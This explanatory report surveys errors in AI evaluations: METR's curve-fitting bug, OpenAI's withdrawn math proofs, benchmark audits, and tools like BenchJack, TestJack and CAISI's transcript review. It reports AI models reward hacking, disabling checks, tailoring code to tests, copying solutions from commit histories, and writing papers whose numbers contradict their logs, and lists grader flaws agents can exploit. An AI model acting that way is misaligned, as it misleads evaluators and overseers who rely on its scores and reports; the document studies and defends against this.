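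For a weak model, most of the data come from tasks too long for it, so the same flattening tends to lower its 50% horizon. Models in between have data on both sides of their horizon, and their estimates changed less. The effect of the mistake therefore grew as models improved, even though the code stayed the same.

Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR explained the change in detail and compared the old and new figures for all the models. It also looked for other problems, because finding one mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others". METR kept the penalty in the code for convenience but changed the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

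METR doesn't say who found the mistake or when the penalty was added to the code. It first published time horizons in March 2025, so the published figures can't have been wrong for more than about a year.

The error was well within METR's error bars, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, was about 12 hours, so a factor of two would mean a range of 6 to 24 hours. Anyone who took the error bars into account would draw much the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 before and after the correction.

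The mistake matters more for the trend because the penalty shifted the results for all the strongest models in the same direction, while error bars mostly reflect chance in which tasks are in the set. A figure that needs a 20% cut is 25% too high. If horizons double every six months, that error puts the newest models about two months ahead of where they should be, and someone extrapolating the trend would carry it forward.

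Other defensible choices changed the result by more than the mistake did. When METR gave all models the same slope, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to a little over 8 hours, and this version predicted unseen results best. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the figure from 12 hours to just over 7. When METR asked, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks.

One of METR's experiments shows that the corrected curve can still be too shallow. METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as passes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve flattens to account for them and the 50% point moves to longer tasks. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent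 models, and many raised the 80% horizons.

A code reviewer could have caught the penalty by comparing the program with the formula it was supposed to implement. Someone who read only the written method would have missed it, because the method was correct. A better check, which needs no careful reading, is to invent a model with a known horizon and slope, generate passes and failures from the formula, and see whether the program recovers both numbers. With the penalty in place, the estimated slope would have been consistently too low.

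### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, generated by an unreleased model, that report results on 372 open problems in mathematics. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it obtained results on roughly 9% of them. The release was also a claim about the model's ability, so publishing the number of attempts was good practice. Readers can tell little about how often a model succeeds from a list of successes alone.

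*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved. For another 27%, the model had settled special cases. A headline reading "AI solves 372 open problems" would therefore have failed a claim review even if every proof was correct.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two used a construction from that manuscript, so they failed too. It isn't clear whether someone at OpenAI or an outside reader noticed the error first. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated September 18 in its file name. If OpenAI's model finished it then, the company had it for 18 days before the release.

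By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level. Together with the three withdrawals, that makes 17 proofs with known faults in the first four days. Removing the three withdrawn results from the list would lower the overall success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%, though that wouldn't help a mathematician who had started building on one of them.

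OpenAI published a brief correction, recording the withdrawals and the reason for them in a public history file in the same repository as the manuscripts. A reader who comes across one of these papers can easily look up what happened to it, which isn't true of Sakana's February claims.

### What OpenAI checked before release

The main check OpenAI describes is formal proof. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that OpenAI released versions of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify that each step follows from the ones before. OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI had also taken advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results, and set up rules for revising and citing the papers. It doesn't mention having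 mathematicians read the proofs before release.

OpenAI warned in its release notes that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The warning was useful because readers could check which results it applied to.

A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because Lean would have rejected the step that depended on it. But Lean can't establish that the statement it verified is the one mathematicians were asking about. If someone translated the problem into code incorrectly, the proof could be flawless and still answer a different question. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Construct validity in a benchmark poses the same difficulty, and in both cases a person has to read the question to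 check that it is the intended one.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematics library. A specialist can compare the statement with the original problem in a few minutes and leave the proof to the computer. An outsider has also replicated the computer's check.

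Results that depend on one another need more care. One of the model's papers, 62 pages long, answers a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other papers in the release, neither of which had been confirmed by October 10. If either had an error like the one in the withdrawn manuscript, the answer would be unproven too. OpenAI could reduce this risk by first formalising the papers that others depend on, even when they are less interesting.

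Human review of all 722 manuscripts would have required about 28 years of work if a specialist needed two weeks for each, which is only a guess. Reading only the ones that other manuscripts rely on would have taken much less work and might have caught this error.

### Comparing the corrections

| | Size of the error | Time before correction | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's kernels | A reported 150-fold speed-up was about a 3-fold slowdown | About a day | The kernels themselves |
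| METR's time horizons | Recent 50% horizons up to 25% too high | Not known, at most about a year | Results, and about 15% of the tasks |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | 3 of 722 withdrawn, 14 proofs repaired | Under a day for the withdrawals, up to four days for the repairs | All the manuscripts, with Lean proofs for 42% of results |

Sakana's figure for that one kernel was wrong by a factor of about 450, while METR's figures were wrong by a factor of at most 1.25. Sakana's error attracted attention because specialists found the claim hard to believe, and running a single program was enough to refute it. METR's numbers didn't look odd, because an estimate of 15 hours is as believable as one of 12, especially when both have wide error bars.

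Openness clearly helped in Sakana's case, because without the published kernels, readers might have doubted the speed-ups but couldn't have shown that one of them was a slowdown. But access didn't guarantee a quick discovery. Outsiders also had METR's results, and at least one, Gus Hamilton, fitted a different curve to them. Fitting a different curve tests whether METR chose a sensible formula, but it reveals a mistake in METR's own fit only if someone also tries to reproduce the original numbers and investigates a small difference.

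How quickly an error is corrected also depends on how many people are looking. When OpenAI released 722 proofs, some of them on famous problems, mathematicians around the world were reading them within hours. Most evaluation reports get far less attention, so the OpenAI case doesn't show that readers will usually find a faulty step in a day, or that a lab can safely leave the checking to them.

These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they include only mistakes that someone found and the organisation admitted. Even for the mathematics manuscripts, where the total is known, the 17 faulty proofs among 722 manuscripts are only those that people found in four days, and there could be far more.

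This selection also makes large errors look more common than they are. Imagine 100 published results with one error each, 20 of them large and 80 small. If readers find 90% of the large errors and 10% of the small ones, the public record will contain 18 large errors and 8 small ones. Someone who studied only the corrections would conclude that about 70% of errors are large, when the true share is 20%. METR's penalty is the kind of mistake such a record would mostly miss. It came to light at an organisation willing to publish a long account of its own model's weaknesses, whereas a company that keeps its code private and never revises a number would have no corrections to count.

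## Audits of evaluation code and transcripts

The corrections above began when someone happened to notice a mistake. Auditors instead choose a set of benchmarks, tasks or attempts and check all or a sample of it, so they can estimate what share is faulty. Their estimates depend heavily on what they include in the set and what they count as a fault. For example, one audit of SWE-bench Verified found major flaws in 4% of its tasks, while another found a way to cheat on almost all of them.

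### Passing by doing nothing

One set of tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, puts the agent on an airline's support desk. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent can look up and change bookings in a database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it, and the agent should refuse them. The grader therefore passes the agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged.

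In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, because 38% of them are impossible and an agent passes those by leaving the database unchanged. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues call this a 38% overestimate, meaning 38 percentage points, because an agent with no ability should score zero. Not every agent's score is 38 points too high, because an agent that reads the rules and refuses deserves to pass, but an agent that gives up passes too. An agent that solves 30% of the possible tasks and leaves the database unchanged on all the impossible ones scores about 57%, whether it understood the rules or got stuck.

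In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader only checks whether certain text from the database appears in the answer, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. This raises the total overestimate from 38 to 40 points. The developers could have found the larger flaw in minutes by running an agent that does nothing before release. They could then have paired each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one and given credit only when an agent got both right.

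Zhu and colleagues found these flaws with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they compiled from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist covers whether only an agent with the relevant ability can solve the task, whether passing the grader means that the agent solved it, and whether the published report states the benchmark's limits. They applied it by hand to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven in their grading, and all ten in their reporting.

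Experiments also measured the effects of some of the flaws. KernelBench tested each GPU kernel on random numbers but never varied the input's shape or memory layout, so kernels that worked for only one shape or layout passed. This overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. The kernels in that experiment came from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, which had learned to exploit the grader, so the figure may be lower for other systems.

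OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, had the opposite problem. Websites had changed since its release, breaking 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate is right only if the agent would have passed all 13 tasks if they had worked, so it is probably an upper limit.

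The checklist also exposed flaws in CVE-Bench, which some of the same researchers had built to test whether agents can break into vulnerable web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a trace in the logs that an agent could leave even if the attack failed. Zhu and colleagues report that their fixes reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### Flawed tasks that hide ability

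*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a system that uses an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to check tasks, because reading them by hand is slow. The agent reads a task's instructions, reference answer and grading code, then judges whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, seeing only the instructions, would produce something that the tests accept. It rates a flaw as minor if the developers could pass with some extra work, and as major if no amount of expertise would help.

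The audit cost roughly 60 cents a task, so the researchers could afford to cover 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major flaw in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor flaws in another 15.1%. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, for example, a model has to install an old version of Windows in an emulator and let outside programs send it keystrokes. The test looks for the control channel at one file path, which the instructions never mention.

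The researchers recalculated scores without the flagged tasks for five benchmarks with published results for each task. For this, they used a second version of the audit, in which the agent also reads transcripts and test output. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, almost certainly in percentage points, the unit in the paper's charts. The leading SWE-bench Verified entry's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%.

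The increases suggest that flawed tasks had led the benchmark to understate the models' ability, but probably by less than those averages imply. Both averages seem to come from removing tasks with minor flaws as well as those with major ones. A minor flaw makes a task harder without making it impossible, so removing such tasks also makes the benchmark easier. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed only the tasks with major flaws, the leading entry's score rose to 84.1%, a gain of 4.9 points instead of 11.6.

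The agent could also see which attempts had failed. If this made it more likely to flag those tasks, removing them would raise scores even if the tasks were sound. The researchers checked for this and found that the agent had also flagged many tasks that models passed. Failure alone therefore doesn't explain the flags, though it may still have influenced them.

OpenAI found similar flaws when it decided in February 2026 to stop using SWE-bench Verified. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that, of the 138 problems OpenAI's auditors examined, 35.5% had tests that required specific function names the task didn't mention, and 18.8% had tests for unrelated features. Both faults make the grader reject correct work.

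OpenAI's other reason was that the answers had leaked into training data. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google had memorised some of the original fixes. Memorisation raises scores and makes the unfair tests worse, because a model that has memorised a fix can reproduce the function name and pass a test that a better programmer who hasn't seen the fix would fail.

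OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's auditors then judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%, so models scoring 80% must be passing at least a third of them.

Some of those passes may come from tests that are too lenient, and others from copying. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes the same problem in the company's own model. Staff became suspicious when the model suddenly jumped to first place on SWE-bench Pro without a similar gain on other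 benchmarks. It had found reference solutions in project history left inside the task files. After removing that history, the staff read a sample of attempts and found several more kinds of reward hack, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent. They found similar hacks in other companies' models.

### Passes that shouldn't have counted

An audit of tasks can miss a wrong answer that passes a reasonable-looking test. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits individual attempts to find such answers. An AI agent lists a task's requirements, looks for any that a passing attempt may not meet, and writes a new test for it. The new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second AI agent then checks that the task required the tested behaviour.

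One task, for example, was to assign values to selected positions in a list. The official tests always took the new values from a separate list. One attempt passed them but failed to reverse a list by assigning the list's own values back to it, because the code overwrote values it still needed. In another task, a model cut the end off a compressed file because the official test only checked that the file had become shorter. The tests accepted wrong answers in both cases, though the first looks like an honest oversight and the second is reward hacking.

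The researchers collected 8,862 attempts by recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five coding benchmarks. The official tests had passed 4,487 of them, and TestJack rejected 1,545 of those:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share of passes rejected | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
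| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The 34.4% is a share of the passes, while the overall score fell by 17.4 percentage points. DeepSWE supplied 80% of the rejected attempts, so the totals mostly describe that benchmark. Because the researchers did not audit failed attempts, their method could only lower scores.

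### What models could exploit and what they do

Several of the ways to pass without solving the task depend on weak separation between the agent and the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI system built to look for such weaknesses and write a program that exploits them. The program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. Hao Wang, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song worked on both BenchJack and TestJack, so the two projects aren't fully independent.

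BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and the researchers sorted these flaws into eight classes. The last column shows how many benchmarks had a flaw of that class serious enough to enable the main exploit. Four benchmarks count in two rows.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and grader share an environment, so the agent can alter the grading | 4 |
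| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference solution | 2 |
| Unsafe input handling | The grader runs or interprets material from the agent without protection | 2 |
| Manipulable judge | Text in the answer can sway a language model that grades it | 0 |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | 1 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The agent can pass by meeting an easier condition than the real task | 1 |
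| Trusting the agent's output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have changed | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that it doesn't need | 0 |

The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. In most cases, a single design flaw affected almost every task. A coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Its patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack ran again it often found new exploits, and the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on those four. The others had weaknesses that only a redesign can fix, such as running the agent and grader in the same process.

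Wang, Li and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover the design of the benchmark, from isolation to permissions. The seventh covers the attacks that designers should try on their own benchmark before they release it.

Even if models could cheat on almost every task in a benchmark, its scores may still be accurate if they rarely try or rarely succeed. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it searched transcripts of its past evaluations to find out how often models had cheated. Three language models read each transcript, along with a list of known cheats and the intended solution, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10 that the evaluated model had cheated. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat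 in the results.

Successful cheating was mostly rare. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give the share of all attempts that passed because of it:

- 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where models found answers online
- 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, where models looked up later versions of the code, and another 0.2% where they disabled checks or tailored the code to the tests
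- 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where models crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability

All of these figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that solves a puzzle, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by tailoring its code to the tests or disabling checks, which added one percentage point to its score. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that some newer models cheat far more.

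Some of the "cheating" broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench hadn't told models they had to use the specified vulnerability. Other instructions were too strict and ruled out research that CAISI considered reasonable. CAISI rewrote the instructions and decided to run its coding tests without internet access. Whether a model knew it was cheating doesn't affect the accuracy of its score, but it matters a lot if someone cites the result as evidence of dishonesty.

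Much higher figures come from GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make real software run faster. A solution succeeds if the program still works and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speed-up. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 judge each attempt several times and took the majority verdict. On average, it classified 30% of a model's attempts as reward hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. For some models, including o3, hacks that passed the tests made up 30% of attempts, which is the source of the headline claim of "up to 30%".

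These percentages are shares of all attempts. Most of the hacks didn't count towards the benchmark's score because they fell short of the 95% requirement, and only 1–5% of attempts were hacks that met it. The 30% figure is more useful for understanding what a model does when a task is difficult, and the 1–5% figure for reading the leaderboard.

### Whether scores are too high or too low

SWE-bench Verified appears in several of these audits, and their results look incompatible until one sees what each team examined:

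| Auditor | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% of the tasks had material flaws |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | The instructions and grading of all 500 tasks | 4.2% had major flaws, 7.2% only minor ones |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Whether a program could pass without solving the task | It could on almost every task |
| CAISI | About 2,500 attempts by five models | At least 0.3% passed by cheating |
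| Yao and colleagues | 805 passing attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% did not do what the task asked |

OpenAI looked where tests were likely to have rejected correct work, and its audit suggests that scores are too low, while Yao and colleagues looked only at accepted work, and their audit suggests that scores are too high. Both can be right, because tests can make both kinds of error. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 805 of 1,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, and TestJack rejected 61 of those passes. If 61 of the 195 failures were correct, the errors would cancel out and the original score of 80.5% would be right.

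That is plausible, given how many flawed tests OpenAI found among the problems that models tend to fail. But none of these teams checked both the passes and the failures in one set of attempts by the same standard, so the net error is unknown. A future audit could do this with a random sample of each.

Overall, scores on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro are more likely to be too high than too low. TestJack lowered the DeepSWE score by about 20 percentage points. To offset that, 1,240 of the 3,388 attempts marked as failed, or 37%, would have to be correct. The equivalent figure for SWE-bench Pro is 219 of 711, or 31%, which is more plausible because OpenAI judged so many of the benchmark's tasks to be broken.

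### Changes in rank

Flaws that affect all models equally can change scores a lot while barely changing the ranking. After Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed tasks with major flaws, the top three entries kept their places on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Most other leading entries on SWE-bench Verified moved by at most two places. Buchanan, Linderman and Re had also found that repairing Terminal-Bench 2 barely changed its ranking.

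Removing tasks with minor flaws as well changed the rankings more. One SWE-bench Verified entry fell from fifth to thirteenth, but its new score was 87.5%, against 88.3% for the new fifth place, and chance can easily produce a gap of 0.8 points. Entries this close together never had a reliable order, so the fall is weak evidence about either the agent or the flaws.

When some models exploit a flaw more than others, correcting for it changes the ranking. After GSO began subtracting detected hacks from scores, o3 dropped from second to sixth. A company choosing a model from the old leaderboard could have picked o3 partly because hacks had raised its score.

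### When the auditor is wrong

Most of these audits depend on language models, which also make mistakes. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had human reviewers check 56 of the major flaws reported by the version of their agent that doesn't see transcripts. The reviewers fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. They also checked 25 flaws that the version that reads transcripts reported in SWE-bench Verified, and fully agreed with 92%.

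The agent also misses flaws. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 problems that could affect a model's result, and the agent found 14 of them. OpenAI's auditors found flaws in about 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks they examined, while the agent, without transcripts, reported major or minor flaws in only 57 of all 500 tasks. Either the agent missed at least 25 of the tasks that OpenAI considered flawed, or OpenAI used a stricter standard.

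These errors shift the agent's overall figure in opposite directions. If only 73% of its reports of major flaws are right, the share of tasks with major flaws falls from 25.7% to about 19%. If it also misses a third of the real ones, the share rises to about 28%. This calculation is rough because it treats flaws as if they were tasks and uses error rates from a few well-known benchmarks. But it suggests that the auditor's mistakes alone don't make the 25.7% figure wildly wrong.

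TestJack bases its verdicts on tests that anyone can rerun, so they are easier to check than a model's opinion. It is harder to tell whether the task required what the new test checks for. Yao and colleagues also built a version that audits only a few attempts at each task and applies the resulting tests to all the others. On three benchmarks, this version rejected 1,863 attempts, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and the full audit also rejected only 49% of those 1,863. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions. If so, someone who read the instructions slightly differently could get a rejection rate well above or below 34.4%.

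Judging whether a model has cheated raises the same difficulty. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then compared several detection methods against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the hacks their detector reported and used the results to improve it. This helps reduce false alarms, but rereading only the flagged attempts cannot reveal hacks the detector missed.

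CAISI took more precautions against missed cases. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people read the results and narrow the criteria. Telling the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on hacking puzzles, where an unusual solution can be legitimate.

### Famous benchmarks and the rest

Most auditors choose well-known benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues started from those that leading AI companies use or that have won awards, and most of the ten in BenchJack are also popular. This makes sense because an error in a popular benchmark misleads more people. But these benchmarks have also had more users to report faults, and their maintainers have had more reason to fix them.

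In Auto Benchmark Audit, human reviewers checked flaws that an agent had reported in 12 benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release models. The paper gives task counts for 11 of these benchmarks, and the agent reported major flaws in 442 of their 3,151 tasks (14%). In the remaining 157 benchmarks, it reported major flaws in 8,377 of 31,134 tasks (27%).

Part of that gap comes from subject matter. Across all 168 benchmarks, the rate of major flaws was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but 42% in both medicine and safety. But the famous benchmarks did better even within coding, with major flaws in 4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 6% of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks.

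The figures for obscure benchmarks are also less reliable, because the reviewers didn't check any of the flaws the agent reported in them. For instance, the agent reported major flaws in 115 of the 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench. That looks like a single problem repeated 115 times, and it could lie in the benchmark or in how the agent interpreted it.

Newer benchmarks aren't necessarily better, so replacing an old one may not solve the problem. DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch to avoid the known weaknesses of older benchmarks, yet TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passes on DeepSWE, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the two teams' work, because the attempts came from different models and DeepSWE's tasks are longer, with more requirements to overlook.

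Private evaluations are the hardest to judge because outsiders usually can't examine the tasks or transcripts, yet AI companies use them for some of their most important safety decisions. In CAISI's review, its private version of CVE-Bench had the highest rate of successful cheating, although that is only one benchmark. CAISI found the problem by going back and reading its own transcripts.

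## How many errors review catches, and what waiting costs

Audits count the errors that got through to publication. To work out what share of errors reviewers catch, a researcher also needs to know how many there were before review. The simplest way is to plant errors in a paper, send it to reviewers and count how many they report. Medical journals have done this since the 1990s.

### Papers with planted errors

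In a 1998 study, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to established reviewers. No reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, and many found none.

A larger experiment followed at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. Their 2008 paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyses which errors the 607 reviewers caught. The researchers had put nine major and five minor errors into each of three test papers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one and found, on average, about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

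Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that trained reviewers found slightly more major errors than untrained ones (3.25 versus 2.7), but rates the certainty of this evidence as low. According to ASAPbio, the benefit had disappeared when the researchers tested the reviewers again six months later. In two other trials Cochrane looked at, emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their methods and results. An unenforced checklist, like the one Inspect Evals now offers for self-review, may also have little effect.

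Adding reviewers helps more than training them. If each reviewer independently had a 30% chance of catching each error, two would catch 51% of the errors and three would catch 66%, but it would take seven to catch more than 90%. Real groups do worse because an error that one reviewer overlooks is often hard for the others to see too. A lab would probably catch more errors by having one person read the code and another read the draft than by having both read the draft.

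The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to AI labs. A journal reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest, which makes reviewers seem to catch fewer errors than they do. Journal reviewers also usually work from the manuscript alone, while a colleague can open the code and question the person who wrote it. But the colleague may share the author's assumptions or be reluctant to delay a friend's release.

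### Automated audits of benchmarks

Software can do some of this checking for an evaluation tool. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and machine setup and asks it to look for contradictions among them. They propose using it before release but tested it mainly on two science benchmarks that were already public, so the results indicate what an earlier audit could have found.

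ScienceAgentBench, the first benchmark, had its 102 tasks checked over several rounds by its creators and nine subject experts. BenchGuard still found 12 faults that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions require a list of drugs in SMILES, a text code for molecular structures, but the grading script checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so a correct answer fails. Someone reading only the instructions or only the script would see nothing wrong.

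Because BenchGuard's own audits produced the list of 12 faults, this test can't show how many others it missed. The second benchmark, BIXBench, allows a fairer test. Experts had revised 17 of a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, and Tu and colleagues split their revisions into 24 separate issues. They then ran BenchGuard with five different models on the original tasks:

| Model | Issues matched exactly | Matched exactly or partly | Reports on all 50 tasks | Cost |
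|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

The best single model matched 54% of the 24 issues exactly, and the five together matched 83%. If the auditors had counted only issues that at least three models matched, they would have kept 11. Several of the researchers work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, though they say the experts revised the tasks independently of BenchGuard.

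The study can't give a false-alarm rate for BenchGuard, because the experts may not have found every fault. Depending on the model, 56% to 83% of BenchGuard's reports on the revised tasks at least partly matched an expert's revision. Across all 50 tasks, 272 of the 383 reports did not match. The researchers reviewed these in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong signs of a fault, involving problems in five tasks. Most of the others were minor clarifications, general warnings or scientific judgement calls. A lab using BenchGuard would therefore have to read many unimportant reports, but could do so in an afternoon.

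Some reports that didn't match were still useful. The experts had not flagged that one reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention, but all five models reported it. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know why a solution works the way it does tend to forget that the instructions don't explain it.

Tu and colleagues also argue that one review before release isn't enough, citing SWE-bench Verified, where later audits found faults that the original experts had missed. Answers can leak into training data after a review ends, and a better model may find a correct solution that the grader's author never considered. They recommend running automated audits while people are still building a benchmark, when faults are easier to fix, and combining them with expert review.

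Giving the auditor more material helped when the material was detailed. On ScienceAgentBench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each matched 7 of the 12 faults when they saw only the benchmark's files, and 10 when they also saw a program that an agent had written for the task. On BIXBench, where the added material was only short summaries of what an agent had done, the five models' combined total rose from 20 issues to 21, and two of the models did worse.

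### Reviewing a draft without the files

Reviewers of a finished report need to compare the text with the work behind it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 135 papers written by AI agents. The Carnegie Mellon-led team asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then examined every submission four times against rules the scientists had reviewed. One rule was that every number must trace to a log.

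The judge found that 114 of the 135 submissions broke at least one integrity rule. In 90, the paper didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't completed. Many submissions had more than one of these faults. None of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions for a successful follow-up.

A submission failed if it broke a single rule, and a typical submission faced about 18 integrity checks. Under a looser standard that let a submission fail up to 10% of its checks (usually one), 104 would still have failed, so the strict standard wasn't the main reason for the high failure rate.

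Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined the errors in more detail. Some are small. One paper reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another reports ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. The researchers also traced 211 reported results from about 17 submissions by hand. They found the right source for 158. Another 47 numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a baseline that the paper's method was supposed to beat. The other six were not in the files.

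A reviewer therefore can't verify a number just by searching the files for it. In this sample, that search would have accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The reviewer has to know which run produced the number and what it measured. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. It certified 85 of the 211 results, of which 78 were right. But most of the results it didn't certify were also right, so the lack of certification is a reason to check further, not evidence of an error.

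The exact count of 114 depends on the judge. The original judge passed six of a set of 30 submissions. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade the same 30, it passed 12 but still failed most of them.

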